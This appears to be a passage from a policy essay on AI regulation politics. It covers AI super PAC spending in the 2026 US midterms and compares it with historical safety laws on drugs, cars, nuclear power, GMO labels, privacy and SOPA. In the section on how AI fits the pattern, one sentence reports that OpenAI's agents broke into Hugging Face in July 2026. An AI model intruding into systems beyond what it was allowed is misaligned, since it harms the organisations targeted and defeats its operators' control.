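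The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, as summarised by HR NEWS, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and, by 26 October, only $8.5 million on the general election. About 5 per cent of their direct spending went to competitive general-election races. American Mission and a linked committee, Building the Future, made their network's biggest gamble on Darline Graham, a Republican who had taken over her late brother's Senate seat in South Carolina that July. They spent $4.8 million on her, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who both lost.

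Flint's defeat suggests that calling a district "safe" can be misleading. In the spring, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described his district as reliably Republican.

### Why win rates say little

A group can produce a high win rate without changing a single result. Suppose that it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 per cent chance. On average, 42 of the 48 will win even if the group's money has no effect:

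**(40 × 0.95) + (8 × 0.5) = 42**

Leading the Future's total was 41. The probabilities in this example are invented, but they show why the network's record is about as consistent with no effect as with a large one. Pro-Israel groups had an even better record in 2026. The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that 169 of the 185 candidates they backed won, despite some prominent defeats and a fierce argument over whether their support had become a liability.

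Public First's record of 10 wins in 17 races is just as hard to interpret. Its supporters could say that it took on harder races, such as the one in Manhattan, and so deserved more credit for each win. Testing that claim would require knowing how many wins people expected beforehand. Ten would be impressive if forecasters had expected seven, but disappointing if they had expected twelve.

Spending on safe seats can still matter, because the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress and relatively few people vote in it. Leading the Future told TechCrunch that money does more in primaries, where it can make a candidate's name known and influence their approach to AI policy. It spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary in Illinois. Public First spent $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly survived a primary challenge. A few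 thousand votes can decide these contests, so the money is most likely to have mattered there. But both networks also favour incumbents and candidates with powerful endorsements, so winning a primary doesn't prove that their money worked.

A candidate who benefits from super PAC money may still disagree with its donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. Donalds signalled support for Governor DeSantis's AI bill of rights during the campaign, and he later favoured state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Public First also ran advertisements for him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after his election. Jimmy Panetta of California, who got almost $600,000, stressed American innovation and competitiveness, though he might have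 said the same without the money.

### A Democratic year

The national swing makes the close races hard to interpret. Voters were angry about the economy and about Trump's war against Iran, which had raised petrol prices. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said "we won on affordability", according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*. Hindustan Times' *Ken Paxton to Mike Collins* (2026) reports that Kansas elected a Democrat to the Senate for the first time in 94 years. In such a year, Graham might have lost South Carolina even if the AI industry had spent nothing.

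The two sides' spending also favoured different parties. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026) cites Newsweek's count of the federal filings, in which pro-industry groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Any group that spent mostly against Republicans would have looked effective in 2026, whatever its advertisements were about.

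Public First's results suggest that party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. It backed several Republicans who wanted safeguards, and they lost too, according to UA.News. After voters turned against data centers, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a halt to new permits for them, but he still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium. She told voters that his halt existed only on paper, and they may have agreed with her. But Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thinks that changing position earlier would have helped Abbott, though he doubts it would have won him the race.

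Data centers may have helped Democrats beyond the general swing. In the August survey, people who opposed a local data center were more likely to say they would vote for Democrats, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't prove that the issue changed their votes, because some people may have decided to vote Democratic over petrol prices and then adopted the party's position on data centers. The survey also measured voting intentions before most of the campaign had taken place.

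Jimmy Gomez's defeat in California is harder to attribute to the swing, because he is a Democrat and his party was winning. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. Progressive challengers did well elsewhere that year, and that could fully explain his loss. If Guardrails Alliance's spending did change the result, this was a victory for a super PAC as well as for voters.

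### Who can claim success

Brad Carson of Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Bores said that allying with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Kovacevich told Nazzaro and Frazin that people who called it an AI election were "just wish-casting", because it was a referendum on Trump and his economy.

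Kovacevich is probably right about the main cause, but his argument doesn't show that Leading the Future's plan worked. The network needed politicians to believe that regulating AI would end their careers. By November it could point to one prominent defeat, of a candidate who had started as an underdog, and several politicians who had written AI bills had won. Fairshake's original example had also become less persuasive, since Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate race two years after the crypto industry spent $40 million to remove him.

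Opponents had also begun using candidates' ties to the industry against them. A Democratic group ran an advertisement in South Carolina saying that data centers were "bankrolling" Graham's campaign. Arab48 reported that in a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said that support from AI super PACs would make them less likely to back a candidate. Most candidates the networks backed won anyway, but a candidate in a close race might still be wary of their support.

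Matt Sledge of The Intercept thinks the networks cut their spending once they saw how the public felt. This could be true of Leading the Future, which reported $34 million in cash and stayed out of most competitive races. But Public First had also spent almost nothing on the general election, although its position was popular. Both groups may instead have thought primaries offered better value.

Carson's claim is also overstated because Leading the Future doesn't need a majority in Congress to prevent strict federal rules. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, observed after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Each legislator who is willing to hear from the network makes a bill a little easier to block or weaken. However, preemption would also need 60 votes.

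Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. The election results can't confirm this prediction about how legislators will behave.

### What a proper test would compare

Researchers could learn more by comparing races than by counting winners. The New Republic reports that 20 of the 43 most competitive House districts had data center proposals. If data centers turned voters away from Republicans, the party's share of the vote should have fallen more since 2024 in those 20 districts than in the other 23. Developers don't choose sites at random, so the comparison would have to allow for differences in income, energy prices and how rural each district is.

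Television market boundaries often cut across congressional districts, so some voters see a super PAC's commercials while neighbours choosing between the same candidates don't. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of the advertising from that of the candidates and, mostly, from that of the national mood. This would work better in Montana or South Carolina than in Manhattan, where everyone lives in the same television market.

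To find out whether voters reward support for AI safety law in particular, researchers would need to compare members of the same party, in similar districts, who voted differently on the same bill. The 99 to 1 vote on the moratorium can't be used for this because almost everyone voted the same way. Recorded state votes on bills like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be better, ideally with a survey of whether constituents knew how their legislator had voted.

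Measuring deterrence requires a different comparison, because deterrence affects people who were never targeted. Researchers could compare how many AI safety bills each legislator sponsored before Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores with how many they sponsored after his defeat. Any decline should be steepest among those who plan to run for Congress, since they have the most to fear from a federal super PAC. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, so researchers have time to record which legislators are considering a bill before the network picks its next target.

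## Medicines, cars and nuclear power: laws that followed visible harm

Legislators have written AI safety laws mostly to prevent disasters that haven't happened. The United States passed its main laws on medicines and cars after visible harm, and changed how it regulated nuclear reactors after an accident in 1979. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that puts an issue on the legislative agenda. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), added that the public and policymakers learn of such an event at about the same time, which gives weaker groups a chance to influence policy.

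A disaster can provide the political cover that a stalled safety bill may lack. That happened with medicines, and a corporate scandal had much the same effect for cars. But industry often kept something valuable in the same law or won it back later.

### A drug bill that took five years

In June 1933, Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a bill to replace the food and drug law of 1906. The old law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) act against mislabelled or adulterated products, but only once they were on sale. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, David Cavers calls the fight that followed "a campaign of attrition". Cavers helped draft the bill and admits he is a biased judge.

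Few people besides the affected industries and some national women's organisations followed the bill. Cavers found that the New York Times had put it on the front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He blamed the lack of coverage on newspapers' fear of losing advertising. Five months after the bill became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it.

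Industry lawyers wrote rival bills, and almost every congressional district had a business with something to lose. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict the FDA's power to seize a misbranded product in several places at once. The restriction would have protected medicines like Banbar, a weed extract sold for diabetes. Banbar was harmless in itself, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die.

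Cavers thought the companies held back from killing the bill because they depended on consumers' goodwill and expected another campaign if the bill failed. They wanted a law that would satisfy the public without interfering with their business. Consumers' Research, a natural ally of the bill, made this easier by attacking each compromise so fiercely that many liberals gave up on the bill, while the women's organisations kept working to limit the damage.

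In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections. The company had dissolved the drug in poisonous diethylene glycol and checked the product only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. More than 100 people died (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The FDA recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons, but it had legal grounds to do so only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

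Copeland soon introduced a short bill on new drugs, and Congress added a similar provision to the larger bill, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938. A manufacturer now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, sales could begin.

### What the deaths changed

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin say scholars commonly hold that regulatory laws follow tragedies, and they use the 1938 act to question that view. There is good reason to doubt it. Cavers saw little risk at any point that Congress would pass no law at all. Ballentine writes that Congress had settled most of its arguments by 1937, and credits the deaths only with speeding up the result.

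The deaths had a clearer effect on what the law required. Cavers attributes the rule on new drugs directly to them, and the main bill had lacked such a rule for four years. Carpenter himself says in WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA* that the tragedy did the most to bring about the requirement that drugs be approved before sale.

Public horror at the untested drug did little for the parts of the bill that dealt with other matters, and industry went on winning there. In March 1938, only a few months after the deaths, Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as makers of patent medicines wanted. The commission could usually do little more than order a company to stop. In June, apple growers who feared limits on pesticide residues persuaded the House to make the new law's regulations easier to challenge in court, although negotiators from the two houses then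 softened the clause.

Officials also had to make the public see the deaths as a national problem. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, recounts that the press first played the story down as one about black southerners treating venereal disease. This changed when Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died. Mothers of young victims wrote to Roosevelt, according to ACSH, a group that often defends industry on health questions. The hundred deaths might have had less effect if the public had continued to believe that only other people were affected.

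### Kefauver's bill before and after thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. His bill would have weakened drug patents to increase competition. In June 1962, officials from the Kennedy administration, Senate staff and industry lawyers met without him and agreed on amendments that removed much of what he wanted.

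The thalidomide scandal saved part of the bill. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence, and in July Kefauver's staff helped the Washington Post tell her story. Americans then learned that the company seeking approval had already given 2.5 million tablets to doctors, who passed them to about 20,000 patients in what the company called clinical trials.

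Congress passed a stronger bill unanimously that autumn. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and had to wait for the FDA to approve it rather than for a deadline to pass. The law also tightened the rules on experiments, factories and prescription drug advertising. Time (1962) wrote that the bill had changed so often that few doctors or patients could tell what Congress had enacted.

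Kefauver had originally complained about high prices, but the newspaper photographs were of babies with missing limbs. The companies kept their patents. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, notes that most of the provisions meant to increase price competition had been dropped.

A law passed in these conditions may also solve the wrong problem. The Cato Institute (2024), which favours limited government, argues that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent thalidomide, and that it caused deaths by discouraging useful new drugs. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* criticises the law for relying on animal tests, even though thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice.

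Cato is right that the old law had already kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but the drug reached American patients through those loosely run trials, which the new law restricted. Cato's argument about lost drugs is stronger. A patient who dies because nobody developed a medicine is much harder to identify than a child injured by one, so the public is unlikely to demand a correction.

### Ralph Nader and General Motors

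Cars killed nearly 50,000 Americans a year in the mid-1960s, but there was no single disaster comparable to the elixir. Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama had held hearings on car safety since 1956 but won only narrow laws, such as one on cars the federal government bought. Most people blamed crashes on drivers.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, that car manufacturers knew how to make crashes less deadly but spent their money on styling. In the first chapter, he accused General Motors of selling the Chevrolet Corvair with a suspension that made it prone to go out of control.

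Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut had already begun hearings the previous summer, where General Motors executives had to admit how little the company spent on outside safety research. It had made a profit of $1.7 billion in 1964 and spent about $1.25 million on such research.

General Motors then drew much more attention to the story by hiring private detectives, who asked Nader's acquaintances about his politics and his sex life. After reporters found out, the company's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader in front of Ribicoff's subcommittee and television cameras on 22 March 1966. Voters who had no opinion on suspension design could easily understand that a large company had spied on its critic.

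The Johnson administration proposed a bill that allowed the government to set safety standards but didn't require it to. Senators changed the bill to make setting them compulsory. The Senate passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act by 76 votes to 0 in June, and the House followed by 371 to 0 in August. The act also required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects.

The carmakers won some concessions despite the unanimous votes. Congress left out criminal penalties and capped fines for a related series of violations at $400,000, about 0.02 per cent of General Motors' 1964 profit. The act also stopped states from setting their own standards on any aspect of safety that a federal standard covered. The car industry got the kind of preemption AI companies have sought, but had to accept compulsory federal rules in exchange.

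### Twenty-nine years to get airbags

In 1969 the government proposed requiring automatic restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. Manufacturers could install either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The Department of Transportation proposes automatic restraints |
| 1972 | The department requires them in new cars from August 1975 |
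| 1974 | Congress gives itself a veto over future airbag rules |
| 1976 | The department suspends the requirement in favour of a trial |
| 1977 | A new secretary brings it back, starting with 1982 models |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration delays it, then cancels it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rules the cancellation unlawful |
| 1984 | The department phases in automatic restraints from 1987 models, with an escape clause |
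| 1991 | Congress requires airbags in all new cars by 1998 models |

The carmakers had lost in Congress in 1966, but this fight took place in agencies and courts, which few voters followed. In April 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained about the airbag plan to President Nixon in the Oval Office, and White House recordings later made the conversation public. The department later offered manufacturers a temporary alternative, an "interlock" that kept a car from starting until people in the front seats fastened their belts.

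Drivers hated the interlock. Some found that a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Constituents complained so much that in 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring interlocks, and added the veto over airbag rules in the same law. Public pressure weakened the law in this case. People who support a safety rule in a poll may turn against it when it inconveniences them daily.

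Insurance companies, which pay for injuries, preserved the airbag rule. When the Reagan administration cancelled it, the insurer State Farm was among those that sued. The Supreme Court found that the government hadn't properly explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The Court said the car industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Nader's supporters alone might have struggled to sustain such a lawsuit for years after the public had lost interest.

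Even then, the 1984 rule's requirement would disappear if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed adequate laws making people wear seat belts. Manufacturers paid for a campaign to pass such laws. Many states did, but too few of the laws met the conditions. Carmakers later used the rule as a defence in lawsuits. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled by 5 votes to 4 that a driver couldn't sue Honda under state law for leaving an airbag out of a 1987 car, because the federal rule had deliberately given manufacturers a choice.

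Some of the industry's objections were valid. Carmakers had warned in the 1970s that airbags could kill children and small adults, and early airbags did inflate with enough force to do so, causing roughly 300 deaths. But the government estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017, so the delay probably led to many more deaths. The 1966 law remained in force, and several of its other standards took effect quickly. Carmakers had the most success resisting the airbag rule, which would have been the most expensive for them.

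### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

Orders for new nuclear plants in the United States collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only about 13 between 1975 and 1978, and then none for decades. They later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. These dates make it hard to accept activism as the main reason construction of new plants ended, though activists often get the credit or the blame.

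Utilities had also misjudged demand. Electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. High interest rates made any large plant expensive, and utilities cancelled coal plants too. Reactors also cost far more than utilities had expected, even before interest, as the Congressional Budget Office documented in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008).

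| Construction began | Reactors | Average cost above first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 169% |

The first group of reactors cost twice as much as planned, although utilities began building them a decade before the largest protests. This is good evidence that the industry had serious cost problems of its own, but activists may still have made them worse. In 1971, opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that forced the government to review reactors' environmental effects properly, which delayed licences across the country.

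Delay is expensive because a utility pays interest on a plant that isn't earning anything. If it has already spent $3 billion, borrowed at 12 per cent, another year of hearings costs it $360 million:

**$3 billion × 0.12 = $360 million**

Protest, regulation and cost are therefore difficult to separate. Neither "rising costs" nor activism accounts for the whole $360 million, because activists played a part and the plant was already late for other reasons.

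### What protest and state laws achieved

California is the clearest case of public pressure producing a state restriction. Opponents of nuclear power put Proposition 15, which could have shut down existing plants, on the June 1976 ballot. Days before the vote, the legislature passed milder laws that banned new plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently. Voters then rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one, and similar measures failed in six other states that November.

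The campaigners lost the vote, but California still got a law that stopped new plants, because legislators had wanted to offer voters a less drastic alternative. The San Diego utility abandoned a planned plant called Sundesert in 1978 after the legislature refused to exempt it from the law. By then utilities elsewhere were giving up on reactors without any such law, so California's restrictions probably prevented fewer plants than their wording suggests.

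Only the federal government could regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, and the utilities argued that federal law therefore preempted California's restriction. But in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the restriction because California had justified it on economic grounds, arguing that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close. States facing a federal AI law could try the same approach, though Congress could write the law to prevent it.

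Protesters had less success when they tried to block a site directly. Police arrested more than 1,400 people who occupied the construction site at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977. One of the two planned reactors opened in 1990, after the plant's main owner had gone bankrupt.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused new operating licences for about a year and required evacuation plans for the area around each plant. The evacuation requirement gave opponents a better way to block plants. At Shoreham on Long Island, the county government decided that safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in a plan. New York's governor supported the county, and the utility gave up a finished plant that had cost more than $5 billion. Local opposition does seem to have been decisive in this case.

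In 1987 the industry regained some of what it had lost, when the commission decided that it could approve a utility's own evacuation plan if local officials wouldn't cooperate. The decision helped Seabrook open but came too late to save Shoreham.

France also had large protests in the 1970s but kept building reactors. Its state-owned utility had firm government support, and opponents had few hearings or local vetoes to use. American activists had more effect because they had more opportunities to delay reactors, and because the investment they opposed was already going badly.

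### When a disaster leads to a law

With the drug and car laws, somebody had already done much of the drafting, or at least knew what to ask for. Copeland, Kefauver and Ribicoff could use the public's attention before it faded. People could also picture the victims, whether poisoned children or, in Nader's case, a man whom a company had tried to discredit.

No deaths could be confidently traced to the Three Mile Island accident, but it still led to stricter rules because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had the power to make them. An existing regulator can act on an accident that isn't shocking enough to make Congress pass a law.

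These conditions don't guarantee a law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators from both parties proposed extending background checks, which most voters wanted. In April 2013 the proposal got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. A committed minority opposed it, and guns already divided the parties. The 1938, 1962 and 1966 laws can make focusing events look more powerful than they are, because people remember the disasters that produced laws better than those that didn't.

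### How far AI fits the pattern

Supporters of AI safety laws have more legislative text ready than Copeland had for regulating new drugs in 1937. Congress could copy California's rules on reporting or Illinois's on audits, and the FRONTIER Act already includes a power to suspend dangerous models. Lori Trahan and Scott Wiener could sponsor a bill after a disaster. The parties so far disagree much less about AI than about guns.

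Catastrophic AI risk has lacked visible human victims. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the obvious victim was a company. By contrast, parents who believe that chatbots contributed to their children's deaths have testified in Congress, which helps explain why bills on children and chatbots have moved faster than bills on catastrophic risk. The history of the 1938 law suggests that a disaster mostly strengthens rules against the harm people have just seen. A deadly cyberattack might therefore lead to a strict law on AI and hacking that does little about biological weapons.

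In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues that rare catastrophic risks tend to worry experts more than the public, and that the reverse is true of risks people have experienced. AI only partly fits this pattern, because most Americans already worry about it. But they rank it low among their concerns, which is roughly what Wiener would predict for a harm they have never experienced.

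AI also differs in how much a government can do after the first disaster. FDA inspectors could track down 240 gallons of poisonous medicine pharmacy by pharmacy. Once a company has published a model's weights, people can keep copying them, and no inspector could collect every copy. The FDA also had staff who understood drugs and had spent years preparing for a new law, whereas no federal agency has comparable authority over AI models.

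Some critics of the industry want to borrow from drug regulation before an AI disaster happens. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that one of the main benefits of requiring approval is forcing companies to produce information about their products. The disclosure duties in the state AI laws require a little of this information. But none of those laws requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Congress imposed that duty on drug companies only after the elixir had killed more than 100 people.

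## Food labels, online privacy and internet rules: how industries answered public campaigns

Campaigners for food labels, online privacy and open internet rules had favourable polls, volunteers and sometimes a rich donor, but no disaster like poisoned medicine to cite. Their position was closer to that of AI safety campaigners today. Industries often responded by moving the decision somewhere the campaigners' advantages counted for less.

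### Labels for genetically modified food

California's Proposition 37, on the ballot in November 2012, would have required labels on most foods with genetically modified ingredients. It began with more than two-to-one support, according to Food Safety News (2012), but lost by 51.4 per cent to 48.6.

The "No" campaign had $45.6 million, mostly from seed and food companies, while supporters had $8.9 million. Monsanto alone gave $8.1 million. The "No" campaign warned that labels would cost a household up to $400 a year, which Philippidis traces to a consultancy's report. That figure was based on the assumption that food producers would switch to organic or unmodified ingredients, which costs far more than printing a label. Supporters couldn't afford enough television time to make that point. One of their organisers told WGBH (2012), "You need a certain saturation to have an impact."

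Money may not explain the whole defeat, because Food Safety News also blames supporters for drafting the measure badly and not explaining it. But the collapse shows that an early lead in the polls may not last. Proposition 37's lead disappeared after voters had heard the opposing arguments for weeks, and even in AIPI's poll, SB 1047's lead shrank once people heard both sides.

A similar measure in Washington state lost by about 51 per cent to 49 in 2013, after opponents spent roughly $22 million and supporters about $8 million. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group, gave $11 million of the opponents' money. It had collected this from PepsiCo, Coca-Cola, Nestlé and other members but did not name them in its campaign reports, which spared them the customer complaints some had faced in California. The names became public before the vote only because the state's attorney general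 sued. A court later fined the association $18 million, and the state's supreme court upheld the fine in 2022.

### Vermont's law and its federal replacement

Labelling campaigners did better in Vermont, where they needed to persuade legislators rather than outlast a television campaign. Daloz (2015), a Vermont assistant attorney general, told a congressional committee that the state passed Act 120 in May 2014 after two years of legislative fact-finding. Connecticut and Maine had already passed label laws, but theirs would take effect only if neighbouring states passed similar ones. Vermont's law was therefore the only one that ever required labels, according to Gerrard (2016).

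The Grocery Manufacturers Association and other trade groups sued, arguing that Vermont's labeling law violated free speech and interfered with interstate commerce. The judge let the law go ahead, according to the law firm Covington (2015). Vermont is one of the smallest states, with about 625,000 people, and separate packaging for it wasn't practical. Campbell Soup, General Mills and several other companies therefore announced that they would label their products across the country, which briefly made Vermont's rule a national standard.

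Meanwhile, the industry was asking Congress to override Vermont's law. It took three attempts.

| Date | Federal labels under the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Voluntary | Passed the House, 275 to 150 |
| March 2016 | Voluntary at first | Failed in the Senate, 48 to 49, when it needed 60 votes |
| July 2016 | Compulsory, but a QR code was enough | Passed the Senate, 63 to 30, and then the House |

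Vermont's GMO labeling law, Act 120, took effect on 1 July 2016, and the Senate voted on the federal labeling bill six days later (Morgan Lewis, *One Step Closer to a National GMO Labeling Law*, 2016). President Obama signed the bill on 29 July. It barred states from creating their own label rules or keeping existing ones in effect (Keller and Heckman, *President Obama Signs S. 764 into Law*). Any state requirement had to be identical to the federal one, so this was not floor preemption (National Law Review, *Forget About Vermont!*, 2016). Vermont stopped enforcing Act 120 on 2 August (Office of the Vermont Attorney General, *GE Food Labeling Rule*, 2020).

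The Department of Agriculture had two years to write the federal rules, and companies didn't have to follow them until January 2022. Compulsory labels had lasted about four weeks, and shoppers waited more than five years for the replacement. Even then, they might have to scan a code on each product to learn what was in it. The department's rules also exempted refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them.

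Fraboni (2017) argues in *A Federal GMO Labeling Law* that the weaker rule informs consumers without misleading them about safety, since a prominent label can look like a warning. Most scientific reviews had found approved genetically modified foods to be as safe as other foods. But Vermont's labels don't seem to have frightened people. In 2018, the economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk estimated that the labels had reduced opposition to genetically modified food there by 19 per cent, relative to the rest of the country.

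### How closely AI preemption resembles the label fight

The fight over food labels is the closest precedent for preemption of state AI laws because industry complained of a "patchwork" of state rules in both cases and Congress responded in a similar order. Food companies first sought a federal law that would override the states and require almost nothing. The Senate refused, as it later refused the AI moratorium. The companies then accepted a weak national rule in exchange for preemption. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act offered AI companies the same kind of exchange, though its safety rules were much stronger than disclosure by QR code.

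The 99 to 1 vote against the AI moratorium may therefore be less reassuring to campaigners than it looks. Senators who reject preemption with nothing in return may accept it in exchange for concessions, and the public has more trouble judging whether those concessions are good enough. In 2016, shoppers could easily understand a proposal for no labels, but labels by QR code sounded like a compromise.

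Vermont's food label rule differs from the frontier AI laws in two ways. Vermont has one member in the House of Representatives, whereas California, New York and Illinois together have 95 of the 435. The label rule also affected thousands of packaged foods sold nationwide, so differing state rules were a real problem for food companies. The argument against a patchwork of state rules is weaker for the frontier AI laws, because they apply to only a few developers.

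Vermont's start date also put pressure on Congress, because companies would soon have to pay to comply or break the law. But California and New York have already passed their frontier AI laws, and the largest developers have said they can accept them. Finally, label campaigners wanted information about food that most scientists considered safe, whereas many AI researchers believe the risks that the frontier laws address are real. This makes it harder for a member of Congress to dismiss those laws as a response to public ignorance.

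### A privacy law made under threat

In 2018, California's legislature gave in to a privacy campaign with no votes against. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had spent about $3 million to put an online privacy measure on the November ballot. It would have let people find out what data companies held about them and stop companies from selling it. His campaign needed about 366,000 signatures and submitted more than 600,000.

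Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon had each given $200,000 to a committee opposing the measure. Facebook stopped supporting the committee in April, after news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of its users. The scandal made it awkward to campaign against a privacy measure.

Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the last day he could take it off the ballot. Legislators put new text into an existing bill a week before the deadline. Both houses passed the bill, the California Consumer Privacy Act, on 28 June, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day.

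The companies disliked the statute but feared the ballot measure more. California's legislature can't amend a law passed by voters unless the law itself allows this, and Mactaggart's measure would have required a 70 per cent vote to amend it. The legislature could change an ordinary statute by simple majority, so companies could lobby for changes the following year. The statute also let people sue only over data breaches, while the measure would have let them sue over other violations too. By accepting the statute, Mactaggart avoided an expensive campaign that he might have lost.

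An example with invented numbers shows how the threat changed what companies were willing to accept. Suppose the ballot measure would cost the industry $500 million, the statute would cost $300 million, and a campaign against the measure would cost $50 million. If voters had a 60 per cent chance of passing the measure despite the campaign, fighting it would cost the industry, on average:

**(0.6 × $500 million) + $50 million = $350 million**

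The industry should therefore accept the $300 million statute, though it would have opposed it without the ballot measure. If the measure had a 40 per cent chance of passing, fighting would cost $250 million, so the industry should fight. The threat works only if companies think they would probably lose the vote, and the food companies had shown that a large early lead doesn't guarantee that a measure will pass.

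It also needs a deadline and someone with the power to withdraw the measure. A petition to legislators has neither, so they can put off acting on it. In June 2018, legislators knew that the measure would go to voters if they did nothing.

### Protecting the statute from amendment

In 2019, business groups tried to change the law by backing bills that would have narrowed the definition of personal information and exempted some uses of data. Legislators rejected or shelved the broadest bills but gave employers a temporary exemption for data about their workers. The state's attorney general supported a bill that would have let consumers sue over any violation, but it did not pass the Senate appropriations committee.

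Mactaggart still thought the law was vulnerable, so he went back to the ballot in 2020 with Proposition 24. It created a privacy agency and allowed the legislature to amend the law only in ways that furthered its purpose. The measure passed with 56 per cent of the vote. The large technology companies spent almost nothing against it. Its most prominent critics included the ACLU's California branches, which thought it too weak.

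In the same election, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted their drivers from a state law on who counts as an employee. The measure passed easily. Companies can use ballot campaigns just as Californians can, including by putting a measure on the ballot to threaten a legislature.

California's privacy law has lasted. In 2022, a federal privacy bill that would have overridden much of it cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2, but House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat, objected to that provision and the bill never reached the floor. Vermont had nobody in a comparable position. Other states have also passed consumer privacy laws, and National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026) counts 24, though many are weaker.

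But a ballot measure can't protect the rules an agency writes. In 2025, California's privacy agency cut back its draft rules on automated decisions after businesses and Governor Newsom objected. The law still protected privacy rights, and most Californians probably never heard about the draft rules.

AI safety campaigners can threaten legislators with a ballot measure in only some states. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only California lets citizens put an ordinary statute on the ballot. Outside those three, Massachusetts also allows it, which could matter if its legislators hesitate over their stronger bill. There are no national ballot measures, so campaigners can't use this threat against Congress.

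### The day Wikipedia went dark

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate were bills against foreign websites accused of piracy. They would have let the government and copyright owners obtain court orders to cut a site off from payment companies and advertising. Courts could also have ordered internet providers and search engines to block the site. Film studios, record labels and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bills, which had sponsors from both parties.

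On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia replaced its English articles with a black page for 24 hours and helped American readers find their representatives' contact details. More than 8 million people looked them up. Reddit also shut down for part of the day, and Google covered its logo and promoted a petition that received about 7 million signatures.

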